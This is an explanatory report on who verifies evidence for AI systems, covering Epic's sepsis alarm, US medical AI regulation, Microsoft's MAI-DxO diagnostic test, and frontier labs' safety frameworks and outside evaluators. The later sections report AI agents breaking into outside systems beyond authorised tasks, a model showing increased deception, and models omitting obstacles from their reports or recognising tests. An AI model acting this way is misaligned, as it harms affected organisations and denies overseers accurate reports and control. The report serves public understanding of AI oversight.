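| Definition of sepsis | AUC, all encounters | AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reporting | 0.94 | 0.84 |
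| Sepsis-3, used to train the model | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public-health surveillance | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The choice of patients changed the result as much as the definition did. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Few of them had sepsis, and many were probably easy for the model to score as low-risk. The right-hand column is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alarm mainly for admitted patients.

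The AUC was highest under SEP-1, but at every threshold a larger share of alarms was correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate test, although they say they found no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis.

A hospital can also choose whether to evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a version with no local training both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest relevant score, they found an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alarms were correct. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the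 AUC fell to 0.62 and 4% of alarms were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after it went off, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

The other two teams got better results when they scored individual predictions, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours at Wong and colleagues' four health systems and 0.84 over eight hours in Massachusetts. Local training may explain some of the difference, and the Boston researchers also averaged their results hour by hour. Their figures are a reason for caution about the untrained version and about muting, but they do not show that the second version fails everywhere.

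All these tests share a limitation that changing the threshold cannot fix. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to records, they count only patients for whom doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors never recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient is counted as not having it, and an alarm that caught it would be counted as false.

The second version is clearly better than the first, but many hospitals have not switched. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first.

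Evidence that either version saves lives is thin. Epic has cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alarm based on the first version came into use. But that study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may simply have started recording milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived. Wong and colleagues recorded deaths but did not design their study to measure the model's effect on them, and Dutta and colleagues' own silent test could not have affected them.

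## Clinical AI: who checks the vendor's evidence

Outside researchers published their tests of Epic's sepsis alarm years after it went on sale. In the US, the vendor of a clinical AI tool nearly always designs the pre-sale test. Who else looks at the results depends on the tool's legal route.

| Route | Who designs the test | Who checks the evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Manufacturer | FDA |
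| Update under an agreed change plan | Manufacturer | FDA checks the plan, but not each later result |
| Decision support exempt from FDA review | Vendor | Nobody, unless the hospital does |
| Predictive tool in certified record software | Vendor | The hospital, using facts that federal rules make the vendor disclose until the end of 2026 |

The last row can overlap with the others, because record software may contain both devices and exempt tools.

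### FDA clearance

Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The manufacturer designs the study and submits the results, and FDA staff can ask for more. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, 668 of them through 510(k). Only three went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

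According to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that assesses plaque in heart arteries, clearance based on equivalence does not establish that a device benefits patients or that it would agree with a competing device.

Public records also give little detail about the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found no study details for 323 of the 691 devices, and participants' demographic data for only 31. The median reported sample size was 300. If 30 of 300 people had the condition and the software detected 24 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

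*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that half the devices had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, and that a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which covers devices authorised up to December 2025, linked 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Three had studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

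These counts differ so much partly because they measure different things. A manufacturer can run its software on stored scans and report the result to the FDA without registering a trial or publishing a paper. The researchers also had to match devices to papers by searching, so 12 is probably too low. None of the counts separates manufacturers' own studies from outsiders' tests.

Some devices don't need a trial with deaths as an outcome. More than three-quarters of the 691 devices were for radiology. For software that measures an organ on a scan, a careful comparison with expert measurements may be enough. An alarm meant to change treatment needs stronger evidence, because it can be accurate and still make no difference to patients.

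Manufacturers also update software often, and a new FDA review for every update would be slow. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer runs those tests itself and doesn't need another submission to release the updates that pass.

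Such a plan makes the manufacturer commit to a test before it knows the result, which vendors rarely do otherwise. The protection this gives depends partly on how many attempts the plan allows. Suppose an update must find at least 85 of 100 true cases to pass, and the manufacturer has a version whose real sensitivity is 83%. That version has about a 35% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tries five equally good versions, each on a fresh set of 100 cases, the chance that at least one passes is almost 90%. A sound plan would limit the number of attempts or require a final test on new cases.

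### Decision support outside FDA review

Some software never reaches the FDA. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support tools from the legal definition of a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, a tool must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
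3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion substitutes a doctor's judgement for a test. A doctor can notice that the software has relied on an outdated blood result, but can't tell from one recommendation how often the software is wrong or which patients it misses. At Michigan, the first Epic model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the hospital's threshold. Doctors could not have discovered this by reading the reasons for the alarms that did go off.

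The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not written into law. The FDA will now ease enforcement for certain tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* describes similar leniency for certain prediction software.

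Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. A day later the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Vendors can still test exempt tools thoroughly, and some will, but they don't have to show the FDA the results.

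### A disclosure rule and its repeal

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had required vendors to tell hospitals how they tested such tools. ONC runs the certification programme for health record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

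From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the vendor validated it and how well it performed. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) mentions another, the process for external validation.

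The rule set no pass mark, and it required vendors to disclose information to users, not to the public. A vendor could comply by disclosing that it had tested a sepsis alarm against billing codes. That would help a hospital whose staff knew why billing codes were a problem, but staff elsewhere might have read the same disclosure and seen nothing wrong.

In December 2025 the government proposed to scrap the model cards. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement had applied for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate its usefulness.

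ONC issued the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It was milder overall than the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule still removed the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. Most changes take effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

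The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention AI. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that health systems will now have to develop their own ways to vet AI. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in a contract. Large hospital groups will probably get them, but small hospitals have less bargaining power.

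### Private assurance laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) planned a network of private laboratories to test clinical AI. Its founders include the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. They have the patient data and expertise needed for this testing, but several also build or sell AI. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that big companies and hospitals would be judging their smaller rivals. Federal health officials helped promote the laboratories under President Biden, but the Trump administration has distanced itself from the coalition.

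CHAI now certifies the organisations that test AI tools, not the tools themselves, and a hospital could easily confuse the two. *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) sets out the scheme and describes it as led purely by the private sector.

The handbook gives the customer, who will often be the tool's developer, most of the decisions in the protocol. The customer defines the tool's intended use, the statistical plan and the data the test requires. A data supplier, such as a hospital, prepares the records and attests that they match the customer's specification. The tester runs the software, keeps records that an auditor can follow, and vouches for the software version, the data and the outputs. One certification criterion is that the performance report meets parameters "approved by the model developer".

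Testers who offer validation reports must use CHAI's testing frameworks, including one for sepsis prediction. A shared framework can stop each vendor from choosing the metric that makes its product look best. But the choice of patients matters as much as the metric, and the customer writes the data specification.

The conflict-of-interest policy addresses the objection about rivals. Testers and data suppliers must disclose financial interests and partnerships in writing. The policy bans payments that depend on a particular result and says data suppliers should not have exclusive control over testing. A company that both supplies data and sells AI must keep the two businesses apart. But the penalties are light. A first wilful or negligent violation brings a written warning, a second brings another warning and three months off CHAI's list, and a third brings removal, with a chance to return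 after a year.

Under the policy, a developer can still choose and pay its tester, and it also decides whether to publish the results. CHAI does not see them unless the customer agrees in writing. If Epic had commissioned the nine-hospital study of its first sepsis model under CHAI's scheme, it could have published the best hospital's result and kept the others private. The handbook forbids testers from reporting data selectively, but it lets developers choose whether to list their results in the public registry, which CHAI was still building in 2025.

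### Microsoft's test of its own system

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system makes one language model play five doctors, who propose diagnoses, challenge each other and watch the cost of tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, explain how the test works:

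1. The researchers took 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching between 2017 and 2025.
2. The AI system or a physician reads a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests.
3. A second language model, which has the full case, answers. If the case contains no result for a test, this model invents a plausible one.
4. A third language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

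The journal supplied the cases and the right answers, and Microsoft built the rest of the test. Its researchers took sensible precautions. They hid the 56 newest cases from the development team until the method was final. Physicians checked 508 of the second model's answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis. In-house physicians also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the third model on only five, usually because the model had graded too strictly.

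In the 2025 version, 21 generalist physicians worked without search engines, colleagues or textbooks. Microsoft reasonably wanted to stop them from finding the published answers online, but the rule also took away tools doctors normally use. The 2026 study included physicians who could consult references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the newer results.

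| | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, difficult cases, no references | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2026, difficult cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| 2026, difficult cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

When doctors could use textbooks and online references, Microsoft's lead on the difficult cases fell from 61 points to 47. On ordinary cases, the lead was 33 points. These leads are still large and are good evidence that the system is better than a generalist working alone at naming the disease in a written case. But a hospital would usually send difficult cases to specialists or a team, and Microsoft did not compare the system with either.

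It is also unclear how much Microsoft's product, MAI-DxO, contributed to the results. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% inside MAI-DxO without a budget limit, but the difference was not statistically significant. MAI-DxO did cut the estimated cost of tests by about 40%, and it helped weaker models more. However, Microsoft gave the models only a minimal prompt when it tested them alone, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. In the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) attributes much of the improvement in the 2026 study to stronger underlying models and says the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

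In 2025 most of the hidden cases were too recent to be in the models' training data. Newer models may have learned from some of them, so the researchers would need fresh cases to keep that safeguard.

Every patient in the difficult set had a condition to diagnose, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would produce false positives, such as diagnosing a healthy person with a rare disease. In an ordinary clinic, where most patients have minor problems, these errors could lead to many unnecessary tests. Neither set of cases measured whether patients received better treatment or recovered.

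Other researchers found a smaller lead over physicians when they gave an OpenAI model information about emergency patients. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, and physicians in 55%. The studies used different cases and rules, so the smaller lead is not evidence that Microsoft biased its test.

Microsoft has agreed to share its scoring code and cost estimator with researchers, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). That is more than most vendors share, and it would let outsiders rerun the test with their own cases and prompts. Microsoft also plans to compare the system's assessments of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with those of physicians working independently. The study would test diagnosis under realistic conditions, but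 measuring the effect on patients' health would also require comparing patients treated with and without the system.

### Testing by the buyer

A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing a tool on its own patients' records. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, recommends considering such a test before purchase. Its *Rating the offered AI systems* says the test can check whether the tool works with the hospital's computer systems and how accurate it is on local data. Procurement law requires the hospital to treat competing vendors equally. A hospital that cannot test before signing can add a clause that lets it end the contract if the tool does not perform as expected.

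The exit clause is useful only if the contract defines "as expected". A hospital could require, for example, that a sepsis alarm catch 60% of cases before doctors order treatment, with no more than five false alarms for each correct one. Without such figures, the vendor and the hospital could argue about the result for months while staff got used to the software.

Software can help hospitals check vendors' evidence. *Aival Evaluate, Aival Analysis Lab*, an entry in a British government catalogue that reads like the supplier's own description, describes a tool that lets a hospital compare medical-imaging products on its own scans without specialist staff. Vendors still have to agree to supply results before the sale, and Aival says they usually do when the customer asks. Epic has released free, open-source software for checking predictive models on a customer's own records. Anyone can inspect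 the code, so Epic's authorship matters less than it would for a secret test. But the hospital still has to decide what counts as sepsis and which scores to include, and those choices caused most of the problems with Epic's own figures.

Large hospital systems can make these decisions themselves. Dutta and colleagues, who tested Epic's second model in Massachusetts, had the expertise to compare definitions of sepsis and enough patients to get precise answers.

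A small hospital may have neither. Suppose it admits 2,000 patients a year and 100 of them have sepsis. If an alarm catches 60 of the 100, its true sensitivity is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to expose a very bad tool. If a condition has only ten cases a year and the alarm catches six, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The hospital could wait several years for more cases, but the vendor would probably have changed the software by then.

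Small hospitals could share the cost by agreeing on one protocol and pooling their results. Relying on a large hospital's test is even cheaper, but riskier, because its patients may differ from theirs.

The evidence that local testing should change hospitals' decisions is stronger than the evidence that it does. Wong and colleagues' results give hospitals good reason not to copy each other's alarm thresholds. But many organisations, including Harris Health, installed or kept Epic's first model after outsiders had published poor results for it. Some may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients. Hospitals rarely publish such tests or say which products they rejected because of them.

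## Frontier AI models: developers' own safety rules and tests

A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on old records because it knows which patients developed sepsis. The developer of a frontier model has no such records for the dangers that worry it most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It has to decide in advance what would count as a warning sign and then look for it, under a safety framework that it writes, applies and can rewrite.

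### From a named danger to a release decision

The frameworks use different vocabularies, but most follow the same steps:

1. The developer names the dangers it will test for, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up its own development.
2. For each danger it sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do to pose that danger.
3. It builds or picks tests that should show how close a model is.
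4. Its staff judge whether the results rule the threshold out.
5. If they don't, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, tighter security or closer monitoring.
6. Senior executives decide whether to go on training the model, use it inside the company or release it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the update announced by Google DeepMind (2025) each contain thresholds of this kind.

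| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 update |
| One threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress | "Critical" cyber capability: for example, AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | AI could speed up AI research to potentially destabilising levels |
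| Test | Research tasks, plus a judgement about the overall pace of progress | Internal cyber tests, plus expert assessments | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy make the final decision. If their argument relies on other companies posing similar risks, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders accept or reject its advice.

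Tests for dangerous abilities reverse the usual incentive. A vendor of document-review software wants a high score, but a frontier developer wants a low one, so putting little effort into testing makes its model look safer. For example, allowing only one attempt at each task can lower the score a lot. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques such as repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes the intention to draw out a model's full abilities in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. However, readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the developer tried hard enough to do this.

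### Thresholds without fixed tests

Applying Anthropic's research threshold requires a lot of judgement, even though the company defines its terms carefully. To illustrate doubling the pace of progress, Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, two years' progress would take one year, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

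If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms only, and computing power kept growing threefold, algorithms would improve ninefold and the combined gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half's progress in one year. Reaching 81 would take a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, which is three years' normal progress. AI could therefore transform the company's research without crossing the threshold.

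No single test can measure this. Anthropic has to compare the current pace with the fastest it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and decide whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference. Tests on research tasks help mainly while models fail them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best tests had saturated by August 2026, with models scoring too close to the top for the results to be informative. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration.

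Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified tests in advance. In October 2024 the company began requiring staff to make a case instead that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are real problems, but a developer that can choose its evidence later doesn't have to commit to a test before it knows the result, as a medical manufacturer with an FDA-approved change plan does.

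*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the framework's April 2025 version, notes that this version did not discuss the details of the tests or specify the response to a Critical result. OpenAI had said only that safeguards at that level must cover a model's development as well as its release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. The framework worked in the sense that a test result led OpenAI to restrict its own work before release. But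 OpenAI was deciding what a Critical result required while a model that met the threshold was awaiting release.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for every score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

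| | Median company | Best score on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column describes a hypothetical framework that combines the strongest promise any company has made on each point, and no company's own framework came close to it.

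All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Independent checks were also scarce, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

The low totals partly reflect the choice of criteria. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the risk-management scheme behind the criteria, so the graders marked companies against their own idea of good practice. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The 54% figure is less open to this objection, because it depends only on promises that some company has already made.

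The study also graded only written commitments, so its scores don't measure how well companies test their models or whether they follow their own frameworks. The scores are better evidence that outsiders would struggle to use most of these documents to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

### Promises that changed as models got closer

SaferAI's researchers also found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic and OpenAI made several changes close to when the old wording mattered.

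| Date | Change | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six | It had finished its latest round three days late |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability | It released its o3 model the same month |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard must stop | It applied the stricter safeguards for the first time that month |
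| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did | Two weeks earlier, it had said that one of its research thresholds was becoming hard to rule out |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specified that steady AI progress would not meet its research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI | The period covered by its next risk report ended a week later |

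Most of these examples come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes a log of changes to its framework, with reasons. A company that revised its framework without explaining why would be harder to criticise.

The first change is minor, and Anthropic's reason, that rushed tests were worse, is believable. On insiders, Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the standard took effect.

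OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of the severe harms its framework covers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, pointing out that OpenAI's old Critical threshold had described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

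The most important change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now says it cannot unilaterally follow the recommendations it makes for the industry. It argues that if it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this has not yet happened.

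The argument is reasonable if rivals would carry on with weaker safeguards, but it means the firmest promises apply only in favourable conditions. Anthropic still commits to delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot show that the risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has not matched them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the case Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily.

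OpenAI has a similar exception: it said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). If several developers reserve this right, one company's lapse can give the others a reason to loosen their own requirements.

Anthropic made the July change because its threshold is supposed to detect runaway self-improvement, and progress might well continue at a steady pace if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. The new wording makes the threshold easier to check, because it is easier to observe the pace of progress than to estimate what it would be without AI. It also makes the threshold harder to cross.

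The timing of these changes does not prove bad faith, because a company learns most about a threshold when a model gets near it, though that is also when the company has most to gain from loosening the threshold. Not every late revision weakens a framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first Astra warning, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as deployment.

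### How company practice became the standard

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it listed the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the policy's successes (Anthropic, 2026). After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, the number of companies with frameworks grew to 12.

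The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, then published an account of what such frameworks usually contain. SaferAI's study cites the Forum when describing a typical framework, so even the critics relied partly on the industry's summary. METR's list of common elements includes many of the same items, among them conditions for halting development, the timing of tests and oversight. Companies that agree on these elements can still disagree about their content, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did over persuasion.

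Legislators then built on the companies' frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended drawing on industry expertise, provided that someone independent could verify companies' claims. That makes sense, since few people outside the companies had tried to write such rules. But a practice can become common before anyone has shown that it works, as happened with elusion tests in document review.

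Making safety frameworks legally enforceable may also discourage developers from making ambitious promises. SaferAI's researchers note that California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that the company's voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The split lets a company go beyond the law in its voluntary policy, but probably makes that policy easier to revise.

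### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence in favour of self-testing is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

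OpenAI had already paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures suggest that the company did not treat its tests as a formality.

The decision also has a commercial explanation, since a model that deceives its users and strays from its instructions is a bad product. It is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a model that behaved well for paying customers but was also very useful to criminals. The original Astra is closer to that case, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards.

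Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not ship. To judge whether OpenAI had set the right standard, they would also need the tests, the pass mark and the scores of models that passed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the next models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI decided which of these results mattered most.

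Outsiders could not establish who was doing the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

Incidents that developers have published show what their checks missed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported.

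OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, which also helped others. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment.

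The number of published cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many agent runs the company examined and how it chose them. A company that looks harder will find more cases, so a long list can be a sign of good monitoring.

Anthropic also found a gap in a safeguard that its risk assessment had relied on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. A reader could have checked all the reasoning in the February report without discovering that the filters were off.

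Models also increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring whoever runs it.

Outsiders can check more when a developer shows them its evidence. METR read unpublished material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

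## Frontier AI models: outside evaluators working on the developer's terms

METR could criticise Anthropic's February report because Anthropic had shown it unpublished material. In most outside evaluations of frontier models, the developer invites the evaluator, agrees what it may examine and for how long, and can ask it to leave confidential material out of its report. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says such assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. In voluntary arrangements, the company decides when an assessment is appropriate.

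METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free model access and tokens, the units in which developers sell model use. Much of this work is brief. In early 2026, four companies gave METR a month to assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies provided access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

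METR used this kind of access to review Anthropic's February report and found problems with its evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about whether its model could automate research. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

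### The September pledges

In September 2026, after details of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators much deeper, "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

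Anthropic announced its first paid arrangement on 18 September. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will lead tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or about $200 million a year. By comparison, METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

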